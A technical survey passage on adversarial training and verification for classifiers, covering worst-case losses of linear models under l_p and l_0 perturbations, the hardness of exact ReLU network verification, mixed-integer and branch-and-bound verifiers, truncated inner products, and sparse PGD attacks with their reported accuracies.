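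A change $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y(w\cdot\delta)$, and the adversary wants this to be as negative as possible. By Hölder's inequality, it cannot fall below $-\|\delta\|_p\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. The norm $\|w\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the adversary. For an $\ell_\infty$ set it is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, and for an $\ell_2$ set it is the ordinary length, $\|w\|_2$. One perturbation of size $\epsilon$ reaches the bound, and Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, write it as

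$$\delta_j=-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,\frac{|w_j|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{q-1}}.$$

The inner maximum is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\phi\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\phi\big(y(w\cdot x)-\epsilon\|w\|_q\big).$$

A linear classifier with weights $w=(2,-1)$ has a margin of 1.5 at $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label $y=+1$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\epsilon=0.3$ moves each coordinate by 0.3 against the sign of its weight, to $(0.7,\,0.8)$, which reduces the margin to $1.5-0.3\times3=0.6$. An $\ell_2$ adversary with the same $\epsilon$ moves the input straight towards the decision boundary, to about $(0.73,\,0.63)$, where the margin is $1.5-0.3\times2.236\approx0.83$. The smallest $\epsilon$ at which the prediction can fail is the original margin divided by the dual norm of $w$, which is $1.5/3=0.5$ for the $\ell_\infty$ adversary and $1.5/2.236\approx0.67$ for the $\ell_2$ one.

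The perturbation that minimises the margin maximises every loss that never increases with the margin. Cross-entropy and the zero-one loss are both such losses, so an adversary who maximises cross-entropy also finds an error whenever $U(x)$ contains one. Robey and colleagues' objection to maximising a surrogate loss therefore does not apply here.

With more than two classes, the worst-case zero-one loss of a linear model is still easy to compute. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compare the true class with each rival $k$ separately, which gives a worst-case margin of $(w_y-w_k)\cdot x-\epsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1$ in the $\ell_\infty$ case. Some perturbation causes an error if the smallest of these margins is negative. No such formula gives the maximum of cross-entropy, because it adds up contributions from all the rivals, and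 the perturbation that most helps one rival may hurt another. Linear models also have exact solutions over $\ell_0$ neighbourhoods, where the adversary chooses which coordinates to change.

### The norm inside the loss

The worst-case loss looks like ordinary training with a norm penalty, but the norm is in a different place. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, compare

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x)+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

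Multiplying the weights in the example by 10 lowers the worst-case loss from 0.437 to 0.002, because the robust margin grows from 0.6 to 6. The same change raises the penalised loss with $\lambda=0.1$ from 0.50 to 3.00. A norm penalty always pulls the weights towards zero, but when a model classifies every perturbed example correctly, increasing its weights can reduce the worst-case loss.

Because $\|w\|_1$ is inside the loss, increasing it raises the loss at a rate of $\epsilon$ times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class under the worst perturbation. That probability is 0.35 at a robust margin of 0.6 and 0.002 at a robust margin of 6. The norm therefore affects the loss most on examples that the model gets wrong, or only just right, under attack.

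Yin and colleagues give a reason to combine the two. They study the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels and bounds the gap between training and test loss. If the weights have $\ell_2$ norm at most $W$, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary can add up to $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity, for $d$ coordinates and $n$ examples, and they prove that the dependence on $d$ is unavoidable. If the $\ell_1$ norm is limited instead, the added term is at most $\epsilon W/\sqrt n$. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this removes a factor of 28. When Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, adding an $\ell_1$ penalty to the exact worst-case loss could reduce the gap between robust training error and robust test error.

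### Halfspaces with noisy labels

A linear two-class classifier splits the input space into two halfspaces. With an exact adversary and a convex loss $\phi$, its worst-case loss is convex in $w$, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. Gradient descent can therefore bring this surrogate loss as close to its minimum as desired. Earlier guarantees for robust error assumed that some halfspace classified all the data correctly with a margin. Zou and colleagues instead allow any relation between inputs and labels, and compare the trained classifier's robust error with $\mathrm{OPT}$, the lowest robust error of any halfspace.

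The table gives their bounds on the robust error, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Assumption about the inputs | $\ell_2$ adversary | $\ell_\infty$ adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The best halfspace has no inputs within $\gamma_0$ of its boundary, and $\epsilon=(1-\nu)\gamma_0$ | $\mathrm{OPT}/(\nu\gamma_0)$ | $\mathrm{OPT}/(\nu\gamma_0)$ |
| Cross-entropy | The inputs are spread out | $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ | $d^{1/4}\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}+d^{1/2}\,\mathrm{OPT}$ |
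| Sigmoidal | The inputs are spread out, with mean zero and unit variance in every direction | $\mathrm{OPT}$ | $d^{1/4}\,\mathrm{OPT}$ |

"Spread out" means that when the inputs are projected onto any two directions, their density is bounded above everywhere and bounded away from zero near the origin. The standard normal distribution satisfies this.

If the best halfspace has a robust error of 1%, the square-root bound allows an error of about 10%. Cross-entropy grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so a few mislabelled examples far from it can outweigh many correct ones. The sigmoidal loss is $e^{-m/\sigma}$ for a positive margin $m$ and $2-e^{m/\sigma}$ otherwise, so no example contributes more than 2. This loss is not convex, but Zou and colleagues show that on average each step turns the weights towards the best robust halfspace until the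 angle between them is small.

The better bound holds only under strict conditions. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, $\epsilon$ must be at most of order $d^{-3/4}$, about 0.007 for 784 coordinates, and the ordinary error of the best robust halfspace must be at most of order $\epsilon/d$. All these results guarantee only that some classifier along the training path is good, so the trainer still has to identify it.

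### Which direction the weights take

Suppose that some linear classifier is right on every permitted perturbation of every training example. Scaling up its weights then drives the worst-case loss towards zero, and no finite $w$ reaches the minimum. Many directions have this property, and the training algorithm determines which one the weights approach. This preference is the algorithm's implicit bias. In ordinary logistic regression, gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin on the original data. With an exact $\ell_\infty$ adversary, it approaches the robust maximum-margin direction,

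$$u=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big\{y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\epsilon\|w\|_1\big\}.$$

Li and colleagues proved this in 2020 for step sizes that shrink exponentially with $\sqrt d$. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (November 2026), Feng and Paudice prove it for any constant step size. They show that after $t$ steps the distance between the normalised weights and $u$ is at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which improves on the earlier rate of $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

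A dataset of two positive examples, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, shows that this rate cannot be improved. Without an adversary, the maximum-margin direction is $(0.89,\,0.45)$. The adversary can reduce the second coordinate of the first example to zero, so putting weight on that coordinate no longer increases the smallest margin, and the robust direction is $(1,0)$. Under gradient descent, the first weight grows like $4\ln t$ and the second like $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of the second to the first therefore shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which tends to zero very slowly. This formula gives 0.19 after $10^6$ steps and 0.12 after $10^{12}$.

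Exact inner maximisation does not guarantee steady progress either. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss may go up and down at first, but eventually it never rises again. Feng and Paudice construct data on which the worst-case loss rises infinitely often. This happens because $\|w\|_1$ has a kink at zero. When $\epsilon$ exceeds the size of a coordinate, the adversary can reverse that coordinate's sign, so gradient descent pushes its weight back towards zero and overshoots. With the single positive example $(2,\,0.1)$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and step size 1, the second weight starts at 0 and moves to 0.05, then to $-0.02$, then back to 0.05.

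One such weight does little harm, but many together can outweigh the progress on the useful coordinate. For any $\epsilon<2$ and any number of steps $T>64/\epsilon$, Feng and Paudice construct a single example with first coordinate 2 and $16T^4$ further coordinates equal to $1/(4T^2)$. After $T$ steps, the loss is still above a constant that depends only on $\epsilon$, whatever the step size, because a small step leaves the useful weight too small and a large step amplifies the oscillations. At $T=1000$ the example has 16 trillion coordinates, so it is evidence against a uniform guarantee but doesn't predict what happens on image data. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still falls roughly like $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

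### Charging the adversary for distance

When the model isn't linear, its loss can have many local maxima in $U(x)$. Sinha and colleagues, whose method Yin and colleagues describe as a form of distributional robustness, make the inner problem tractable by changing the adversary. They remove the hard limit and subtract a penalty for distance, as Kim and Kwon do for their soft adversary:

$$G_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

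Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by $\gamma$. If $\gamma>L$, the expression in braces is strongly concave, so it has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size reduces the distance to it by a constant factor at every step.

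The solution also limits the damage from an adversary with a hard limit. A move of length at most $\epsilon$ incurs a penalty of at most $\gamma\epsilon^2/2$, so

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\;\le\;G_\gamma(x,y)+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

The method is distributional in the sense that the same bound, averaged over the data, also covers an adversary who can move some inputs further than $\epsilon$, provided the mean squared distance is at most $\epsilon^2$.

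A penalty large enough to make the inner problem concave, and therefore easy, also makes the adversary weak. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so the adversary moves $x$ by at most the length of the loss gradient at $x$ divided by $\gamma-L$. Consider a loss that varies along one coordinate as $\tfrac12(1-\cos4x')$, with the original input at $x=0$. Its curvature is at most 8, so $\gamma=9$ is enough for concavity. The only maximum is then at $x'=0$, so the penalised adversary does not move the input. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound on the hard-limited loss is 0.045, close to the true maximum of 0.039. For $\epsilon=1$, the bound is 4.5, but the true maximum is 1. The bound can therefore be loose except for small perturbations.

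The smoothness condition excludes networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$, so no finite $L$ exists and no penalty can guarantee concavity.

### Why ReLU networks are hard

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores are linear functions of the input on any region where every unit stays on or stays off. Finding the lowest margin on one such region is as easy as for a linear model. Searching all of $U(x)$ is difficult because, if $k$ units can switch within it, there are up to $2^k$ on–off patterns to consider.

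A small construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that there is no general shortcut. Take a graph, give each node $i$ an input coordinate $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and use two ReLUs per edge to compute $|x_i-x_j|$. The network outputs the sum over all edges:

$$g(x)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}\big(\max(0,x_i-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-x_i)\big)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}|x_i-x_j|.$$

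With the other coordinates fixed, $g$ is convex in each $x_i$, so moving $x_i$ to at least one end of its range does not decrease $g$. Therefore $g$ has a maximiser whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Such a point splits the nodes into two groups, and $g$ counts the edges between them. For a triangle the maximum is 2, because every split leaves at least one edge inside a group. Finding the largest such count for an arbitrary graph is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so maximising a ReLU network with one hidden layer over a box is also NP-hard.

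Verification means deciding whether a network's output stays below a threshold on a whole input region. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on every region that contains an open set. Making $\epsilon$ smaller therefore does not remove the worst-case hardness. Without bias terms, scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases can shift this behaviour from the origin to the centre of any region.

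Hardness here means that a polynomial-time method for all networks would imply P = NP. It does not mean that exponential time is necessary.

Finding the maximum exactly can remain hard even when a network's weights are not chosen precisely. Soltanalian shows this by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The proof encodes a logical formula with $m$ clauses as a network whose maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. With $m=600$, the maximum is 200 if all the clauses can hold together, and at most 180 if at least 60 clauses always fail. A threshold of 190 separates these two cases, and telling them apart is already NP-hard. The gap grows in proportion to $m$, and so does the total effect of the noise, but the noise is too small to close the gap except with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$.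 No exact verifier can therefore run in expected polynomial time on every network with this noise added, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve all problems in NP. The theorem concerns the worst base network, and typical trained networks may be easier.

### What exact solvers can do now

Mixed-integer programming handles the on–off patterns with one binary variable per ReLU. In the standard encoding, as *FormuEvo* (2026) describes it, $a=0$ means that the unit is on and $a=1$ that it is off. If the unit's input $\hat z$ must lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, linear constraints can force its output $z$ to equal $\max(0,\hat z)$:

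$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le u(1-a),\qquad z\le\hat z-l\,a,\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $a=0$ these constraints give $z=\hat z$, and with $a=1$ they give $z=0$. A unit that cannot switch within $U(x)$ needs no binary variable. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses such programs to compute the robustness radius, which is the exact distance from an input to the nearest error. For each wrong class, the solver finds the size of the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that raises that class's score to the true class's score. The radius is the smallest of these sizes.

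The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying every pattern. It fixes some units as on or off, computes an optimistic bound for each case from a convex relaxation, and discards cases where the bound rules out an error. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the best verifiers no longer rely on mixed-integer programs alone. The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

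Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen tools on problems that included image classifiers, aircraft controllers and power systems. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which runs PGD and then tries to prove the property from relaxed bounds without branching, decided 1,551, so branching matters a great deal on these problems. The competition's entrants chose the main track's problems by vote, so the 94% is not an estimate for arbitrary networks. The CIFAR-100 networks had up to 3.8 million parameters, while the vision transformers had only two or three layers and were tested with perturbations of 1/255.

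Even on networks trained to be easy to verify, the best solver sometimes runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 robustness checks on six such networks, of which 2,994 exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per check. These were concentrated in a wide CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon=2/255$, where 14.3% of the checks timed out. The solver certified 60.3% of the test images, so the network's exact robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The range for a narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so the solver cannot determine which network is more robust.

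These verifiers answer the zero-one question for a fixed network, usually once per test image. Adversarial training needs a new answer each time an example is used, and it also needs the point of highest loss. At one second per image, a single pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 14 hours if they were solved one at a time.

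## What changes when the adversary may rewrite a few coordinates?

Stickers on a road sign, broken pixels on a screen and a few substituted words in a text all change only a few coordinates of an input. An $\ell_0$ adversary can change at most $k$ coordinates. For colour images, researchers usually count pixels, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change.

The resulting neighbourhood is not convex. In the three-pixel picture $x=(0.2,\,0.5,\,0.9)$ with $k=1$, the adversary can reach $(1.0,\,0.5,\,0.9)$ and $(0.2,\,1.0,\,0.9)$. The point halfway between them, $(0.6,\,0.75,\,0.9)$, differs from $x$ in two coordinates, so the adversary cannot reach it. The neighbourhood is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of $k$ coordinates, and the number of pieces grows very fast. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about $5\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20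 of them. Each piece is unbounded unless the inputs have a fixed range, as pixel brightnesses do.

### Linear models with bounded inputs

For a linear model, none of these pieces needs a separate search. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and the margin is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$. The most that the adversary can take off the margin by changing coordinate $i$ is

$$c_i=\begin{cases}|w_i|\,x_i & \text{if } y\,w_i\ge0\quad(\text{set } x_i \text{ to } 0),\\ |w_i|\,(1-x_i) & \text{if } y\,w_i<0\quad(\text{set } x_i \text{ to } 1).\end{cases}$$

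These effects add up without interacting, so the adversary should change the $k$ coordinates with the largest $c_i$:

$$\min_{x'\in U(x)} y(w\cdot x'+b)\;=\;m-\big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ largest } c_i\big).$$

For the three-pixel model with the score $x_1-2x_2+x_3+0.2$, the three effects are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Changing the middle pixel alone lowers the score from 0.3 to $-0.7$, as before. With $k=2$, the adversary also sets the last pixel to 0, which lowers the score to $-1.6$. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for colour images, adding up the effects of each pixel's three colour values before ranking the pixels. The adversary can therefore sort 1,024 numbers instead of searching through $5\times10^{41}$ subsets.

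Non-convexity is not a problem here because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. If coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and we measure each change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, the hull consists of the points in the box whose fractions add up to at most $k$.

If the coordinates have no fixed range, the hull is the whole space, even for $k=1$. An adversary can then flip the output of any linear classifier that has a nonzero weight, by making the corresponding coordinate large enough with the right sign. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, give the robust error of every linear classifier as 1/2 once $k\ge1$. That is the error of a linear classifier that ignores its input when the two classes are equally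 likely. But a classifier with any nonzero weight is wrong on every example under attack, so its robust error is 1.

### The truncated classifier

Delgosha and colleagues borrow a remedy from robust statistics, which is to discard extreme values before adding. Let $u_i=w_ix_i$ be the terms of the inner product, and let $u_{(1)}\le\dots\le u_{(d)}$ be the same terms in increasing order. The truncated inner product leaves out the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest:

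$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}u_{(i)},\qquad k<d/2.$$

The classifier predicts the sign of this sum. For example, with $w=(3,1,1,1,1)$, an input of all ones and $k=1$, the adversary can change the first coordinate to $-1000$.

| Input | Terms | Ordinary sum | Terms kept | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| (−1000, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −3000, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2996 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

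The adversary still has some influence, because when truncation removes an extreme value, it keeps a term it would otherwise have removed. If the terms are $-2,-1,1,2,4$, truncation removes $-2$ and $4$, and the sum is $-1+1+2=2$. If the adversary changes $4$ to a very large negative number, truncation removes that number and $2$ instead. The sum becomes $-2-1+1=-2$, which flips the prediction.

This is also the best attack. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) includes a lemma giving the exact range of truncated sums an adversary can reach when all the weights are nonzero and the coordinates are unbounded. The lowest is $u_{(1)}+\dots+u_{(d-2k)}$ and the highest is $u_{(2k+1)}+\dots+u_{(d)}$. In the table's example the range is 3 to 5, so no change to a single coordinate can flip the prediction. The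 inner maximisation for a truncated classifier can therefore also be solved by sorting, even though the neighbourhood is neither convex nor bounded.

Both papers also cite a result that piecewise linear classifiers, including ReLU networks, fail completely against $\ell_0$ attacks. The result cannot be right when stated this broadly, because the truncated sum is itself piecewise linear in $x$. With three coordinates, equal weights and $k=1$, the truncated sum is the median times the common weight, which a small ReLU network can compute.

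### Gaussian mixtures

Delgosha and colleagues determine how much truncation can achieve against the best possible attack when two equally likely classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Their sharpest results assume that the coordinates are independent given the label. Let $\nu_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$ be the strength of coordinate $i$, where $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. They scale the problem so that $\|\nu\|_2=1$, which fixes the lowest ordinary error at 0.159 whatever the dimension.

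Their classifier, FilTrun, deletes some coordinates and applies the truncated inner product to the remaining set $F$. However extreme the adversary's values are, the truncated sum after the attack differs from the ordinary sum before it by at most $8k$ times the largest original term. This leads Delgosha and colleagues to a bound on the robust error. Write $a=\|\nu_F\|_2$ for the overall strength of the coordinates kept, $b=\|\nu_F\|_\infty$ for the greatest single strength among them, and $r=\sqrt{2\log d}$. Then

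$$R_{01}\;\le\;\Phi\!\Big(\frac{16\,k\,b\,r}{a}-a\Big)+\frac1r,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

The lower bound comes from an attack that erases information one coordinate at a time. When a coordinate's value points towards the true label, the adversary sometimes replaces it with a random number, at a rate that makes the coordinate's distribution the same for both classes. The adversary replaces a weak coordinate with probability only about $0.8\,|\nu_i|$, so erasing a whole set $A$ takes about $0.8\,\|\nu_A\|_1$ changes on average. A budget of $\|\nu_A\|_1\log d$ leaves room for inputs that need more changes than average. With this budget, no classifier can have a robust error below $\Phi(-\|\nu_{A^c}\|_2)-1/\log d$, because only the coordinates outside $A$ still carry information.

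Suppose all $d$ coordinates are equally strong, so that $\nu_i=1/\sqrt d$. The adversary can then erase what they all reveal about the label with about $0.8\sqrt d$ changes. With a million coordinates that is 800 changes, or less than 0.1% of the input. If $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, FilTrun's robust error approaches 0.159, as if there were no adversary. The adversary therefore goes from having almost no effect to defeating every classifier around $k=\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. When the strengths are very uneven, the best robust error can instead rise gradually with $k$.

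These statements concern very large $d$. With $k=1$, the upper bound is 0.61 at $d=10{,}000$, which is worse than guessing, and 0.37 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$.

The deletion step matters when one coordinate is much stronger than the rest. Suppose one of a million coordinates has strength 0.01 and the others have strength of about 0.001. The strong coordinate is the most informative, but changing it also does the most damage. Deleting it lets the bound cover a budget about ten times larger and barely reduces accuracy.

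Choosing the set to delete takes a lot of computation. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, proved that this choice is unnecessary when the coordinates are independent. The truncated classifier whose weights minimise the robust error tolerates as large a budget as the best classifier of any kind, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the analysis to other noise distributions, with log-likelihood ratios as the terms of the sum.

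### Learning the weights from a sample

The mixture results assume that the trainer knows the distribution. Delgosha and colleagues drop this assumption and ask what adversarial training on $n$ independent examples achieves. Let $\hat w_n$ minimise the average worst-case zero-one loss on the sample, and let $w^*$ be the truncated classifier with the lowest robust error. For any distribution of inputs and two labels, any $0<k<d/2$ and any $n>d+1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

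$$R_{01}(\hat w_n)\;\le\;R_{01}(w^*)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\,\log\frac{en\left[\binom{d}{2k}+\binom d2\right]}{d}}+5\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on nothing else.

Standard proofs of such bounds count how many different patterns of right and wrong answers a class of models can produce on $n$ examples. Two difficulties complicate that count here. The first is that truncation is not linear. With $k=1$ and equal weights of 1, the inputs $(10,9,-100)$ and $(-100,1,2)$ have truncated sums of 9 and 1, but their sum, $(-90,10,-98)$, has a truncated sum of $-90$. The solution is to express the truncated classifier in terms of ordinary linear ones. The signs of the differences $w_ix_i-w_jx_j$, one for each of the $\binom d2$ pairs, determine the order of the terms and therefore which $d-2k$ of them survive. There are $\binom{d}{2k}$ possible sets of survivors,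 each with an ordinary sum. Counting the signs of these sums along with those of the differences gives $nN$ signs for $n$ examples, where $N=\binom{d}{2k}+\binom d2$. Each is the sign of a linear function of the $d$ weights, so by a classical result at most $(enN/d)^d$ patterns of signs can occur.

The second difficulty is the maximum over the $\ell_0$ neighbourhood. By the lemma on the reachable range, the worst-case loss is 1 if the truncated sum has the wrong sign, or if its lowest and highest reachable values have different signs. Those two values are also sums of $d-2k$ terms picked by rank, so the signs already counted determine their signs too. Weight vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries need separate treatment, but their truncated sum is always zero, and they add only one pattern to the count.

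The theorem assumes an exact adversary and an exact minimiser. Assuming an exact adversary is mild for this class, because sorting gives the worst case. Assuming an exact minimiser is much stronger, because the paper gives no algorithm for finding $\hat w_n$, and finding the halfspace with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general, even without an adversary. The bound is also loose at ordinary sample sizes. For 60,000 examples with 784 coordinates each, the middle term without its constant is 0.49 at $k=1$ and 1.12 at $k=10$.

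### Exact search in small networks

In a network, the effects of the pixels interact, so ranking them one by one no longer gives the worst case. The top-$k$ rule can still minimise a linear lower bound on the margin over the neighbourhood with a single sort. If that minimum is positive, no choice of $k$ pixels can change the prediction.

When the bound is too loose, Deng and colleagues split the problem by which pixels change. One kind of split fixes one more pixel as changed. The other divides a large pool of pixels into smaller, overlapping pools, so that every combination the adversary could pick lies within at least one of them. Each subproblem permits fewer perturbations and so has a tighter linear bound. If all $k$ positions are fixed and the bound still fails, they use a mixed-integer program to check the possible values of those pixels.

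They tested this on 13 small networks, mostly for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They left out images for which an attack had already found an error within the budget, and allowed 30 minutes per image in most cases. Their program certified 99.8% of the remaining images against changes to three pixels, 86.6% against five and 57% against six. The strongest earlier tool certified about half against five. On the one CIFAR-10 network, their program certified four of five images against changes to three pixels, taking about five minutes for each. Experiments on adversarial training allow changes to 20 pixels or more, so they rely on attacks rather than certification.

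### Sparse PGD

Ordinary PGD does badly on this problem. The obvious adaptation, PGD$_0$, changes all the pixels along the gradient and then cancels all but $k$ of the changes, which tends to leave it stuck at a poor local maximum. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, separate the two decisions that the adversary has to make. They write the perturbation as

$$\delta=p\odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $m$ contains a 1 for each of the $k$ pixels to change and a 0 for every other pixel. The array $p$ contains a proposed change for every pixel, whether or not the mask currently selects it.

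The values are easy to update, because the only constraint is that $x+p$ must stay between 0 and 1. Sparse PGD takes a step along the sign of the gradient and clips, as PGD does for an $\ell_\infty$ box. The mask is discrete, so the attack gives each pixel a real-valued score $s_i$ and lets the mask select the $k$ highest scores:

$$p\leftarrow\Pi\big(p+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_p\ell)\big),\qquad s\leftarrow s+\beta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad m\leftarrow\text{the } k \text{ highest entries of } s.$$

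Here $g$ replaces the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. The true gradient is useless because a small change in the scores usually leaves the mask the same. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and $k=1$, for example, the mask selects the first pixel as long as its score stays the highest. The attack therefore computes $g$ as if the mask were a smooth function of the scores. To avoid getting stuck on one mask, it draws new random scores when the mask has not changed for three iterations in a row.

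The update for $p$ has two versions. One changes only the proposals for pixels that the mask currently selects, and the other takes a step of the same size on every pixel. Neither is always stronger, so Zhong and Liu combine both with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, in an evaluation called Sparse-AutoAttack. This evaluation runs each attack for up to 10,000 iterations and counts an image as robust only if all three fail.

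For adversarial training, they used 20 iterations of sparse PGD per batch. They trained a plain version, sAT, and a second version, sTRADES, which uses the TRADES loss. This loss combines the loss on the original image with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. On CIFAR-10, they trained with $k=120$ and tested with $k=20$. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Original images | Sparse PGD, stronger version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
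|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_1$ adversary | 80.7 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| PGD$_0$ with TRADES | 90.0 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The network trained on PGD$_0$ kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD$_0$ but only 4.5% against the full evaluation. On larger images, sAT reached 61.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with 200 changed pixels, and 85.4% on GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, with 600 changed pixels.

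Beliaev and colleagues had earlier used Sparse-RS to generate the training examples. They found that adversarial training alone failed on MNIST and CIFAR images, so they put truncated inner products in the first layer. A weak inner search may explain part of the failure, since Zhong and Liu got almost no robustness from training with Sparse-RS limited to 20 iterations.

### How reliable are these accuracies?

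The sAT network looks twice as robust against sparse PGD, the attack it was trained on, as against random search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attributes this to the size of the changes. A gradient predicts the effect of a small step, but rewriting a pixel is a large step. Suppose that raising one grey pixel from 0 to $v$ changes the margin by $v-3v^2$. At $v=0$ the slope is $+1$, so the gradient predicts that setting the pixel to 1 raises the margin by 1, but it actually lowers the margin by 2. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of changing another pixel was $-0.29$ and $-0.13$, respectively.

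The same paper introduces an attack that uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap, but makes a swap only if it improves the true loss. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, sTRADES had an accuracy of 58.0% under this attack, compared with 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The two attacks gave similar accuracies for sAT, at 34.8% and 35.2%. When the new attack accepted every proposed swap, as sparse PGD does, the accuracy of sTRADES was 87.2%.

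Even 58.0% overestimates the robust accuracy, because Zhong and Liu's networks did worse against square patches. The sTRADES network kept 46.7% accuracy when the adversary could alter two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and the ImageNet-100 network kept 10.0% against two patches of 10 by 10. These pairs of patches contain 18 and 200 pixels, so the attacks also obey the limits of 20 and 200. The robust accuracy at those limits is therefore at most 46.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 60% estimated from the pixel attacks, and at most 10.0% on ImageNet-100, compared with 61.2%. The patch adversary has far fewer options than the pixel adversary, which probably makes good positions much easier to find. There are only about 400,000 ways to place two 3 by 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 image.

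### Training with one step

Training with 20 iterations of sparse PGD is slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single iteration on CIFAR-10 in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack with $k=20$ fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. The collapse of sAT is a case of catastrophic overfitting, but its cause differs from the one usually given for $\ell_\infty$ training, where the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size.

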